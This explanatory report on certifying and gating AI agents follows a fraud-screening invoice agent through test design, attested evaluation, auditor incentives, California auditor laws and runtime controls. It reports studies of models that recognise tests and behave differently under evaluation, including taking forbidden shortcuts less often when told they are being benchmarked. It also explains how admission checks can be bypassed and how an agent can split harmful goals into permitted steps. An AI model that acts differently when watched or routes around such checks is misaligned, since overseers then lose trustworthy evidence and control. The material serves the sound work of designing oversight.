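The calculations also assume that the test cases resemble the agent's real work. If they don't, adding more of the same kind doesn't help. Tuan and Sanyal describe an agent at a Vietnamese bank that screened new customers for money laundering. They ran it in shadow mode, alongside the normal process. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a faulty rule removed the accents from Vietnamese names. A thousand tests with English names would probably not have found the fault.

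Tests also lose value when they leak. Developers who have seen the forged invoices can adjust the agent until it catches those particular forgeries, and its score will rise much more than its ability to catch new ones. A model may also have been trained on published tests. The usual defence is to keep one set of tests for development and a separate, secret set for the final measurement. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), a proposed common format for agent evaluations, plans a sealed mode that aims to make leaks detectable. It would store the expected answers in a form that the software could check but the developers couldn't read. However, outsiders can't point out what a secret test set has missed.

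### Models that recognise tests

Even a secret and varied test can mislead if the model recognizes it as a test and behaves differently. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three families of closed models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within months.

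Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they regard their scores as an upper bound on what models notice unprompted. They did not measure whether the models act on what they notice, and the evidence on that is mixed.

In some results, models behave better when they think they are being tested. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots. In hazardous tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs where its reasoning mentioned a possible test, against 39% of the others. This comparison can't show that suspecting a test caused the difference, and the study found no systematic effect on outcomes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post about a few days' work, reports a more direct experiment. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one task, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a statement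 that the task was part of a benchmark. The same statement barely affected the previous version, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

OpenAI found the opposite effect in its own models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), two OpenAI researchers compared how six models did in a test of whether they respect warnings and in roughly matched cases from real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Their success depended on what they thought the test was measuring. They succeeded in 61% of attempts when they guessed correctly, but in only 23% when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, which made ignoring the warning look like the right answer.

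Other studies have found little effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites two of them. One compared 25 models and found a difference of more than one percentage point in only five. In the other, models' statements that they were being tested had little influence on what they did. The effect seems to depend heavily on the model and the task, so a certifier can't correct for it by subtracting the same few points from every score. In at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

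Testers can at least look for signs that a model recognises when it is being tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that Beam, a language model, mentioned being in a test about as often during safety evaluations as during real use, except in tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards. The report adds that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The wholesaler could get better evidence by running its agent in shadow mode on real invoices for a month while clerks make the actual payments. If the agent catches a far smaller share of frauds than it did in the tests, the tests are flawed, whether or not the model recognised them. But real frauds are rare, so a month might contain only a handful.

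### Attested evaluation

So far the bank has also had to trust that the testers ran the tests they describe on the agent they name. A careless tester could mix up two versions of a model, and a dishonest one could change the score. For example, the current version of *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* produces unsigned reports that anyone who handles them could edit. A certifier's signature would reveal later changes, but the certifier could still have signed a false result.

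In attested evaluation, hardware signs a statement that a particular test ran on a particular model and gave a particular result. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to do this with a trusted execution environment (TEE). It works in three steps:

1. If the model is too large for the TEE, its provider can compress it there. The hardware signs a statement linking the hash of the original to the hash of the compressed version.
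2. The provider sends the encrypted model to a fresh TEE, and the auditor sends the encrypted test program and test data. The TEE decrypts them, runs the tests and releases a single overall result. The hardware signs the result together with the hashes of the model, the program and the data, and the statement goes into a public log.
3. When a customer later uses the model in a TEE, the hardware checks that its hash matches the one in the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the tested model and its score.

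The provider never sees the test data and the auditor never sees the model's weights, so the design also helps prevent leaks. The first step proves that the small model came from the large one, but not that they behave alike. In the prototype, a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B answered 51% of general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 59% for the uncompressed model, although the two set-ups also differed in other ways.

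The prototype was slow and expensive. It used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a TEE that runs on ordinary processors, and produced about two tokens (short pieces of text) a second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor (GPU), the usual chip for this work. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the TEE, $2.61 on an ordinary processor without one, and $0.12 on the GPU. The TEE roughly doubled the cost of using an ordinary processor, and most of the remaining difference came from not using a GPU.

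Later work removed most of that penalty by using GPUs with TEE features. In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built a system on Intel processors and NVIDIA's H100 GPU that hashes the model, the test data and the score, and includes a signed report from the GPU. Tests of three small models took 0.1% to 11% longer than on the same protected machine without these steps. The larger slowdowns came from tests that read many short questions from disk, where the system has to hash each question as the model uses it.

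Those figures leave out the slowdown from the protected machine itself. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured it on NVIDIA's newer B200 chips. Well-configured protected systems ran models about 1–3% slower than unprotected ones, while those using standard software ran 30–40% slower. Asad and Grunseid work for a company in this business, and they did not test whether the protection holds. Their tests used up to eight GPUs together, whereas *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) had described such protection as limited to one GPU at a time. The difference matters because the models that companies are most likely to use are large and need several GPUs.

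If the hardware is sound, attestation shows that the test took place as described. The bank can check that the score belongs to the model with this hash and that nobody edited the score, without trusting the tester, though it still has to trust the hardware's manufacturer. Attestation doesn't show whether the tests were any good. The hardware will sign the result of a fifth attempt without any record of the first four, unless the rules require every run to appear in the log. If a language model judges the answers, the hardware can prove which model gave the marks but not that the marks were right.

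These designs also attest only to a model answering a fixed set of questions. To cover the whole invoice agent, its testers would have to put the system prompt, the agent software and simulated versions of the mailbox and the bank into the TEE as well. If the wholesaler rents its model, it needs the provider's cooperation too. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), the main services through which Google and Amazon rent out models don't yet let customers request answers from a model running in a TEE.

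## Who may sign a safety certificate

Attestation can prove that a test ran as described, but somebody still has to choose the tests, decide whether the result is good enough and sign the certificate. The invoice agent has five possible certifiers, one of which is an accredited auditor, meaning one that a recognised body has examined and approved.

| Certifier | What it can see | Who pays it | Who can dismiss it | Liability for an error |
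|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | The weights and training, but little of the wholesaler's set-up | Itself | Only its own managers | To customers, within the limits of its contracts and product law |
| Operator (the wholesaler) | The prompt, tools and payment records, but rarely the weights | Itself | Only its own managers | To the suppliers and customers it harms |
| Private auditor | Whatever the contract lets it see | Usually the company it audits | That company | Mainly to its client, often up to a fixed sum |
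| Accredited auditor | The same, plus anything the accreditation rules require | Usually the company it audits | That company, and the accreditation body can suspend it | To its client, and to victims in some countries |
| State body | Whatever the law entitles it to demand | Taxpayers, or applicants through fees | The government or legislature | Often limited by legal immunity |

The developer and the operator know the most about the agent, but they gain the most if it passes. An outside auditor gains less from any single pass but still wants the next contract. Even an auditor that charged nothing would need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to the CalMatters article *Newsom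 touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

### Paid auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much this pressure can distort audits. Certain industrial plants there had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly divided 473 plants into two groups for two years. Plants in the control group kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

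In the other group, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors typically reported emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true share was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it wasn't. The plants then reduced their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Since the changes were introduced together, the results don't show how much random assignment would achieve alone.

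AI auditors have much the same incentive, because a company that picks its own auditor can drop a strict one. The comparison is weaker for measurement. Pollution has a legal limit in milligrams, and a second engineer can repeat the reading. A second tester could rerun the forged invoices on an identical copy of the agent, probably for less money than a repeat pollution reading, but the rerun wouldn't reveal that both testers had forgotten to test for hidden text. Random assignment also needs a reasonable number of auditors and clients. That may be realistic for business agents, but only a few companies build the most powerful models.

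### Accreditation and the list of accepted keys

An accreditation body examines a certifier's staff, methods and independence, usually against an international standard such as ISO/IEC 17065, which covers bodies that certify products. It repeats the examination periodically and can suspend a certifier that does not meet the standard. Each EU country has one national accreditation body, and these bodies review each other. This chain of checks ends at an institution, usually a government, that people have to trust without a further check.

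The same chain can exist in keys. The accreditation body publishes a signed list with each certifier's name, public key, dates of approval and the kinds of agent it may certify. The bank installs the accreditation body's public key as its root and downloads the list every day. When the invoice agent presents its certificate, the bank's verifier does the following:

1. It checks the signature on the list, and checks that the list is no older than the last one it saw. Otherwise, an attacker could supply an old list that still included a suspended certifier.
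2. It finds the certifier's key on the list and confirms that the certifier may approve agents that make payments.
3. It uses that key to check the certificate.

The EU already publishes signed lists of this kind for companies that provide legally recognised electronic signatures.

Removing a certifier from the list is harder than adding one. If the accreditation body suspends a certifier for careless testing, rejecting all its certificates immediately would stop every agent it had approved, including the good ones. The accreditation body could let existing certificates expire normally, but with 24-hour certificates the operators would have one day to find another certifier. If a thief has stolen the certifier's key, verifiers have to immediately reject everything signed with it, because the thief can backdate forged certificates.

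### The PIP breast implants

An officially recognized certifier can still miss a fraud. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system. A notified body is a private certifier that an EU country designates to assess products such as medical devices. TÜV Rheinland announced all eight of its visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, and PIP hid the industrial silicone. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after some 300,000 to 400,000 women had received the implants.

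Victims sued TÜV Rheinland, which said that PIP had deceived it too. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read the manufacturer's business records, but had to act once it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court left liability to national law. Germany's highest civil court rejected Elisabeth Schmitt's claim, while a Paris appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. EU law now requires notified bodies to make a surprise inspection of manufacturers at least once every five years.

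A deployment gate would make a substitution like PIP's harder, because the verifier would reject the invoice agent if the wholesaler swapped its model file. The gate helps much less when the client controls what the certifier sees. The wholesaler could show the testers a well-behaved agent and run a different, uncertified one on a computer without a gate. A surprise inspection or a check of the wholesaler's bank statements might reveal the uncertified agent, much as PIP's purchase records could have exposed the silicone.

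The dispute over liability could easily recur. If the agent sends a supplier's money to a thief, the supplier, who has no contract with the certifier, may find, as Schmitt did, that the certifier's liability depends on the country.

### California's auditor laws

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, AB 1405 and SB 813. Together they regulate the people who might sign a safety certificate, though neither law creates one.

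From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 prohibits anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. Testing whether the invoice agent pays forged invoices would probably not count, since the agent could fail that test without the company breaking any state law.

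Under the law, an auditor registers by giving its business details, the laws it audits under, any certifications it holds and a description of its procedures. It doesn't have to pass an exam. The audit report must include the results, suggested repairs for any deficiencies, and the limits of the audit, such as systems the auditor couldn't access. The auditor also signs and dates a statement, which certifies only that it conducted the audit as the law requires.

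Registered auditors may not audit their own work or have interests that would impair their independence, although a reasonable fee doesn't count as such an interest. They also can't assign anyone to an audit who worked on its subject for the client in the previous 12 months. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with the client for a year after the audit. The final law forbids individuals to seek or accept such a job only during the audit, so a lenient auditor could apply for one the day after it ends. If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it from the registry and refer it to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants can meet the reporting and independence rules by following their own profession's standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

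SB 813 adds a voluntary, more demanding status, the independent verification organisation (IVO). Companies, non-profits and universities can apply. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency has to consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, employs people with enough technical expertise, and is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge those companies market rates, but its fee can't depend on the result. It has to report every year on its methods and any changes in its funding. The agency can suspend or remove an IVO under procedures that consider, for example, conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports and poor cybersecurity.

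The ban on result-based fees does not solve the main problem from Gujarat, because a client can still choose a more lenient IVO the next year.

The legal effect of an audit is small. SB 813 expressly doesn't require an audit before developing, deploying or operating an AI system. If someone sues over harm from the system, an audit under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, a law firm's commentary, calls this phrase unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

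An earlier version went much further. Under the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private bodies would have certified AI models and withdrawn certificates from those that fell short. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that these bodies would also have audited their own independence from the industry. Developers would have had equally strong reasons to get certified and to look for the most lenient certifier. The final law largely removes the incentive to seek a lenient certifier, but it also gives companies much less reason to pay for an audit.

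California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, brought forward some deadlines. The agency must now publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and open the auditor registry by 1 December 2027. A verifier couldn't use the registry as a list of accepted keys, since the law doesn't require auditors to provide a public key. The agency may be able to add that requirement by regulation.

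### Several signatures, lotteries and public logs

A verifier can require signatures from more than one certifier. Suppose each certifier approves 10% of bad agents and refuses 10% of good ones, and their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Bad agent gets a certificate | Good agent is refused |
|---|---|---|
| One assigned certifier | 10% | 10% |
| Both of two assigned certifiers | 1% | 19% |
| Any two of three assigned certifiers | 2.8% | 2.8% |
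| Any two of ten, with the developer free to try all ten | 26% | almost 0% |

Requiring signatures from two of three certifiers looks like the best rule here, and it still works if one certifier's service fails or a thief steals one key. But two signatures are worse than one if the developer can collect them from anyone willing to sign. The figures are optimistic because certifiers that use the same test set will tend to make the same mistakes.

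The simplest implementation has each certifier sign separately, so the bank can see who approved the agent. A threshold signature scheme can instead divide one private key into shares. Any two of three certifiers can use their shares to produce a single signature, and no certifier ever holds the whole key. The bank then needs only one public key, but it can't tell from an ordinary threshold signature which two certifiers took part.

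A lottery can stop developers from choosing their certifiers. The developer first submits the agent's manifest, and a public service then publishes a random number. Software hashes the manifest together with this number, divides the result by the number of certifiers and uses the remainder to pick one. Anyone can repeat the calculation. The manifest has to be submitted first because a developer who already knew the random number could keep making small edits to the system prompt until the calculation picked a friendly certifier.

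Certifiers can also enter every certificate in a public log, as website certifiers already do under Certificate Transparency. The log combines the hashes of its entries in pairs, then repeats this with the results until one hash covers everything. Altering or deleting an old entry would change that final hash. An operator needs only about 20 hashes to prove that a certificate is in a log of a million entries, and the verifier can refuse any certificate without this proof. A certifier that watches the log can spot a certificate that a thief signed with its key. The log should also include refusals, so that a bank can see whether nine certifiers turned an agent down before two approved it.

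### Finding evaluators and giving them access

All of these arrangements need people who can test agents well. Demand for them could rise quickly, since California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits (Johnson, 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). If certifiers tested 1,000 agents every quarter, and each test took two people one week, the work would occupy about 175 full-time evaluators. Using three certifiers per agent would raise that to over 500, unless they shared some of the work.

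GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report first published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, notes that the leading AI companies hold much of the technical expertise needed to audit them. AB 1405's 12-month rule therefore excludes some of the people who know a company's systems best. The rule is probably still worthwhile, but it worsens the shortage of experts, and a certifier that can't hire them may still sign certificates.

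Good evaluators also need access. An auditor with only a chat window can test the agent with forged invoices but can't check the parts listed in the manifest. Newsom's order asked for advice on placing IVOs inside the laboratories of large AI developers. The resulting recommendations, published on 16 November, would require that licensed IVOs have sufficient access to models and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The recommendations aren't binding and would need legislation to take effect.

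### Government as certifier

A state body could avoid several of these problems. It can demand access by law, it doesn't lose income when it refuses a certificate, and the company it assesses can't replace it. Voters can also hold a government responsible for a bad decision, at least in principle, whereas a private certifier answers mainly to its clients and owners.

A government that certifies agents would have to compete with AI companies for the same scarce experts, usually on lower pay. *Trust but Verify* warns that AI changes so quickly that acting too early can lock in ineffective policies. A test written into a state agency's rules may be slow to change. If the agency is the only certifier, its backlog delays every agent, and its mistakes affect all of them. Politicians could also press it to approve a favoured company or refuse a critic. Someone harmed by a certified agent may find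 it harder to sue the state than to sue a private auditor.

Under California's November recommendations, the state would set baseline standards, as Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports, and licensed IVOs would turn them into tests. The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lacked independence or expertise. The recommendations also call for the state to consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, which would bring California closer to the system that worked in Gujarat.

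This division seems better than having the state test every agent. Checking dozens of certifiers takes far fewer experts than checking thousands of agents, and private certifiers can update their tests without waiting for a new regulation. The system would still need the repeat measurements that Gujarat used. The state could retest a random sample of certified agents and suspend certifiers whose results it couldn't reproduce. This would require a small team of government testers with the same access as the IVOs.

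## Checking certificates before an agent starts or acts

A signed certificate protects the wholesaler only if some program blocks the agent without it. That program can check for the certificate when the agent starts, as in the invoice example so far. It can also check each time the agent tries to do something with serious consequences, such as sending money.

### Starting the invoice agent on Kubernetes

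Suppose the wholesaler runs the agent on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that Kubernetes manages together, and uses the open-source policy checker Kyverno as its verifier. Its programmers have packed the agent software, the system prompt and the payment limit into a container image, a package with everything a program needs to run. The certifier has attached the safety certificate to the image as an attestation, meaning a signed statement about a file. When an employee tries to start the agent, the following happens:

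1. The request goes to the cluster's API server, which receives every instruction for the cluster. The server confirms that the employee may start programs.
2. The server passes the request to its admission webhooks, which are services it consults before accepting a request. According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, services that modify requests go first and services that can only reject them go last, so the last ones judge the final version.
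3. Kyverno replaces the image's tag with its hash. A tag such as "invoice-agent:3.2" is only a label, and someone could move it to a different file tomorrow.
4. Kyverno checks the signature on the image against the public keys in the wholesaler's policy.
5. It checks the certifier's signature on the certificate and compares the image's hash with the one in the manifest.
6. It reads the rest of the certificate and applies the policy, which might require a future expiry date, permission to make payments and a minimum test score.
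7. If every check succeeds, the server accepts the request and a machine starts the agent. Otherwise the employee gets an error message.

Kyverno's *ImageValidatingPolicy* documents the functions for checking signatures and reading attestations, although its examples check vulnerability scans and lists of components, not safety tests.

The image's hash covers only what is in the image. Many companies keep settings in a separate file, which the cluster adds when the program starts, so that they can change a setting without rebuilding the image. If the wholesaler did this with the payment limit, the image's hash would still match after someone raised the limit to €50,000. To catch the change, the wholesaler would also need to check the settings file.

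Sigstore offers a similar verifier, the *Kubernetes Policy Controller*. It requires an image to satisfy every policy that covers it, but within each policy one accepted signer is enough. A company that wants signatures from two certifiers therefore has to write a separate policy for each.

### A signed model refused for its licence

A verifier that reads a signed statement can refuse a file even when the file's signature is valid. Mikhalev (2026), in *AI-BOM at Admission*, demonstrated this on 3 November with a cluster built to have no connection to the outside world. The cluster refused a model signed with the key it trusted, because the site's policy allowed only two permissive licences, Apache 2.0 and MIT. The model was under version 3 of the GPL, which places more conditions on redistribution.

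Mikhalev's policy sets four conditions for admitting a model. The model must come from the site's own store, under its hash, and carry the operator's signature. It must also have a signed bill of materials (a list of its components and their licences), which must declare an allowed licence. In a test on 18 October, the cluster admitted one correct model and refused six deliberately faulty ones, including an unsigned model, one with a stranger's signature and one without a bill of materials.

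The wholesaler could replace the licence condition with one on fraud tests and keep the rest of the mechanism. In the demonstration, the same operator's key signs both the model and its bill of materials, so the check catches the operator's mistakes but not its lies. The wholesaler should also have a certifier sign the bill of materials, so that its own staff can't write the test results.

Admission control also misses certificates that expire after an agent starts. The API server calls its webhooks when someone creates or changes a program, and the program can then run for weeks. If the invoice agent starts on Monday with a 24-hour certificate, it will still be running on Friday unless something stops it. The wholesaler needs either a scheduled job that shuts down agents with expired certificates or a second check when the agent acts.

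### Ways around the start check

Some checks fail open without the operator noticing. According to KEDA's *Admission Webhooks*, version 2.13 of KEDA, an add-on that adjusts the number of running programs to demand, let requests through by default if its checker was unavailable. Operators can also change the wrong setting. GoLinuxCloud's tutorial *Allow Trusted Images with ImagePolicyWebhook* warns that one Kubernetes image checker uses a setting called defaultAllow, while ordinary webhooks use failurePolicy. Setting failurePolicy to "Fail" doesn't change defaultAllow.

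A checker can also work correctly without blocking anything. Kyverno has an audit mode that reports violations but lets the program start, and its example for vulnerability scans uses this mode. Audit mode is useful in the first weeks, when enforcing a strict policy would stop much of a company's software, but someone has to remember to switch the policy to blocking afterward.

Exempted environments are another weakness. According to Sigstore, its controller checks only those namespaces (named sections of a cluster) that have opted in. An employee who starts the invoice agent in a namespace without the right label skips the check. Administrators can instead have the controller check every namespace except those with an exclusion label, but then anyone who can add labels can create an exemption.

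Administrators can usually switch the check off. Kyverno supports exceptions, which let a team bypass a policy without editing it, and a cluster administrator can delete the webhook. One of Kyverno's examples loads the trusted public key from a settings file in the same namespace as the program. Anyone who can edit that file could install their own key and sign anything. The wholesaler should keep the key where the people who run agents can't change it, and alert someone outside the team whenever an exception appears.

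None of this affects machines outside the cluster. An employee could copy the agent to a laptop, type in the company's bank password and start paying invoices without going through the start check. To stop this, the wholesaler has to control the bank password as well as the agent.

### The Sovereign Assurance Boundary

A broker is a program that holds the passwords and acts on the agent's behalf after checking each request. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, describe a detailed design of this kind. They wrote it for agents that manage cloud computers, for example by changing firewall rules, but a payment can go through the same steps:

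1. The invoice agent proposes to pay a supplier €4,200. It has no bank password, and the bank accepts orders only from the broker.
2. A compiler turns the proposal into a typed contract, a form with fixed fields for the target, the conditions that must hold before and after the action, and how to undo it. Here the fields would include the supplier's account number, the amount and the condition that nobody has already paid the invoice.
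3. Another program collects evidence, such as the purchase order and the delivery record, and hashes it.
4. A scoring program estimates how much harm the action could do. The score, the company's policy and any legal restrictions determine which approvals the action needs.
5. A component called the airlock collects the approvals. Each is a signature over both the contract and the evidence hash, so nobody can reuse it for another payment or after the evidence has changed.
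6. The airlock signs a certificate for this one action. It contains the contract, the evidence hash, the score, the approvals, the policy version and a period of validity.
7. The broker checks the certificate and makes the payment. It then signs a record of the result, which goes into a log that nobody can rewrite undetected.

The score in the fourth step is a weighted sum:

R(C) = αB(C) + βP(C) + γD(C) + δI(C) + ηU(C)

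For a contract C, B measures how many systems the action affects, P the extra access it requires, D the sensitivity of the data, I how hard the action is to reverse, and U how uncertain the evidence is. Engineers set the weights by replaying past incidents and comparing the results with experts' judgements. The score leads to one of six levels:

| Level | He and Yu's example | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
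| 0 | Diagnostic query | The agent can only read |
| 1 | Restarting a batch of programs | A person submits what the agent has drafted |
| 2 | Restarting a program that stores no data | Automatic policy check |
| 3 | Adding computing capacity or undoing a release | Evidence and votes from several automatic validators |
| 4 | Changing a firewall rule or exporting logs | The same, plus human signatures and revocation checks |
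| 5 | Deleting audit logs | Never allowed |

The wholesaler would probably want level 3 for routine payments to known suppliers and level 4 for new accounts and large amounts. A cautious company might put all payments at level 4 because they are hard to reverse, but then people would have to sign every payment and the agent would save little work.

Before it acts, the broker checks the airlock's signature and confirms that the contract is the one in the certificate, that the certificate hasn't expired, and that the policy hasn't changed since approval. To check for revocation, it compares a number in the certificate with the current one. After an incident, a controller raises the current number, which immediately invalidates every certificate with the old number. If the broker can't obtain the current number, it rejects all actions at levels 3 and 4.

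The broker also checks whether circumstances have changed since approval. If a clerk has since paid the same invoice by hand, the evidence no longer matches and the broker refuses to pay it again. It waits until all these checks pass before obtaining a credential limited to this action and contacting the bank.

He and Yu argue that under this design an agent can't act without approval, even if an attacker fully controls it. The argument assumes that outside systems accept orders only from the broker and that nobody steals the airlock's private key. The argument fails if, for example, an old bank password still works on an employee's laptop. The design also accepts false evidence if it has a valid signature from an approved source, such as a warehouse system that has been hacked.

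### The prototype's results

He and Yu built a prototype and ran 500 contracts through it five times each, or 2,500 attempts. Three experts had already labelled each contract with whether the system should approve it and by what route.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Time to approve with a policy check alone (median) | 1.84 ms |
| Time to approve with votes from three validators (median) | 185 ms |
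| Broker's checks (median) | 0.15 ms |
| Time for a revocation to reach the brokers (95th percentile) | 12.4 ms |
| Actions that took the route the experts chose | 96.8% |
| Unsafe approvals | 0.4% |
| Reduction in human approvals, compared with a person approving everything | 68.2% |

These are the paper's own preliminary measurements, taken on one workstation with simulated actions and partly synthetic evidence. Signatures and rule checks took almost no time. The 185 milliseconds would rise if the validators were large language models, which often take seconds to reply, but a supplier won't notice a payment that arrives a few seconds later.

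The rate of unsafe approvals matters more, but the 2,500 attempts are weaker evidence for it than they seem, because each trial used the same 500 contracts. The 0.4% could come from the same two contracts passing every time. Two failures in 500 independent cases are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.3%. The contracts also don't represent any particular company's work, and nobody was trying to find weaknesses between trials. He and Yu describe simpler alternatives, such as the same system without revocation, but the published results cover only the full system, so they don't show how much each part contributes.

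### Separate signatures for each condition

In the Sovereign Assurance Boundary, one airlock signs the final certificate. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* instead relies on signed statements from several independent services, as in the earlier example of a software release. The central hub gives the agent a list of the statements it needs, and the agent collects them but cannot forge them.

In a medical example, an agent needs separate signed statements before it can prescribe a controlled drug. These come from the patient records system, a drug-interaction checking service, and a service that confirms the doctor's licence to prescribe such drugs. If the patient has transferred from elsewhere, the rule also requires a signed receipt showing that the patient's medical records were released earlier through the same hub. Receipts can therefore enforce an order of events. The wholesaler, for example,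 could refuse any payment without a receipt for an earlier, separately approved purchase order.

A thief who steals the warehouse's key can forge delivery confirmations but still needs the other statements. The hub remains a weak point because it either carries out the action itself or issues permission for it. If it approved a payment without the required statements, an auditor could later find that payment in its log.

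### Proving that an action follows a rule

With signed statements, the hub has to see the facts to apply its rule, but the wholesaler may not want to show the bank its supplier list. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes attaching a short mathematical proof to an action. The proof shows that the action satisfies an agreed rule without revealing all the data behind it.

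The method first turns the rule into arithmetic, in which zero means true and any positive number means false. "x equals y" becomes (x − y)², which is zero only if the two are equal. "And" becomes addition, because a sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if each is zero. "Or" becomes multiplication, because a product is zero if either factor is.

Suppose the wholesaler's rule is that a payment must go to the supplier's registered account, and must either be at most €5,000 or have a manager's approval. This becomes:

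V = (p − r)² + L(m) × (h − 1)²

Here p is the account number on the payment order and r is the registered one. L(m) is 0 if the amount m is at most €5,000, and 1 otherwise. The value of h is 1 if a manager has approved the payment and 0 if not. A payment of €4,200 to the registered account gives V = 0, so it passes. A payment of €8,000 to the same account gives V = 1 and fails without approval, but gives V = 0 and passes with it. If one digit of the account number is wrong, the first term is positive and no other term can cancel it, so the payment fails.

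A cryptographic proof system then produces a proof that V is zero for some set of private data. The bank can check the proof quickly without seeing the supplier register or repeating the calculation.

The proof refers only to "some set of private data", so if nothing ties r to the real register, a dishonest operator can set it to a thief's account number and still produce a valid proof. The rule must therefore also require the register to carry a trusted signature or match a previously published hash. Gabbay adds that a proof can't show that the rule was the right one, or that the software translating it into arithmetic was free of errors. The proposal is still mostly mathematics, and measuring the resources needed to produce such proofs remains future work.

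### Recognising the same action in different forms

An approval also has to refer to the right action, however the agent carries it out. The invoice agent might order a payment through the bank's programming interface or by filling in a form on the bank's website. A rule that checks for the name of a payment command would miss a payment ordered through the website.

*CAVA* (Wang, 2026) translates each action into a standard description, with fields such as the operation, the target, the systems it touches and whether it is reversible. It then hashes this description, and the approval applies to the hash. An agent can reword its command without changing the hash as long as the effect is the same, but a different target account changes the hash and requires a new approval. The Sovereign Assurance Boundary needs this less because its broker carries out the contract itself and ignores the agent's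 original wording. CAVA is more useful where agents act directly through their own tools.

Wang tested CAVA on 96 scenarios in 384 variants. It scored 100% on all nine measures, while a rule that matched the literal text scored zero on seven of them. The comparison is weak because text matching is easy to beat and Wang designed both the method and the test. Some parts of the test were also small. CAVA caught all 14 commands hidden inside other commands, but even if those 14 were a random sample, that result is compatible with missing up to 19% of such commands in general. Wang also notes that on some systems CAVA can only watch what an agent does, not block it.

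### What a rule can express

Rules work well for anything a program can look up or count, such as amounts, dates, account numbers, required signatures and whether an invoice number has appeared before. They also work for facts about the outside world if someone reliable records them, as the warehouse does with deliveries.

Rules about single actions miss harm that builds up over several actions. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* acknowledges that an agent can split a harmful goal into steps that each satisfy the rules. A thief who wants €24,000 could send five invoices for €4,800 each. A weekly limit on total payments to each supplier would catch this, but only if someone thought of it beforehand.

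Nobody has a formula for whether an invoice is honest, a price is reasonable for the work, or a polite e-mail is part of a fraud. The validators in the Sovereign Assurance Boundary are meant to judge such questions. Relying on their judgment brings back the uncertainty that rules avoid, because hidden text that fools the agent may fool the validators too. He and Yu require the validators to differ but accept that similar training could give them the same blind spots. For these questions of judgment, the wholesaler can use a rule to decide which payments a person should examine, such as the first payment to any new account.

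### NVIDIA's OpenShell

OpenShell is open-source software that applies some of these ideas to agents already in common use, such as Claude Code and Codex. It runs each agent in a sandbox, a closed environment with limited access to the rest of the machine. According to NVIDIA's documentation, a program called the supervisor starts first in every sandbox, removes privileges the agent doesn't need, and then launches the agent. A central gateway stores the policies and passwords.

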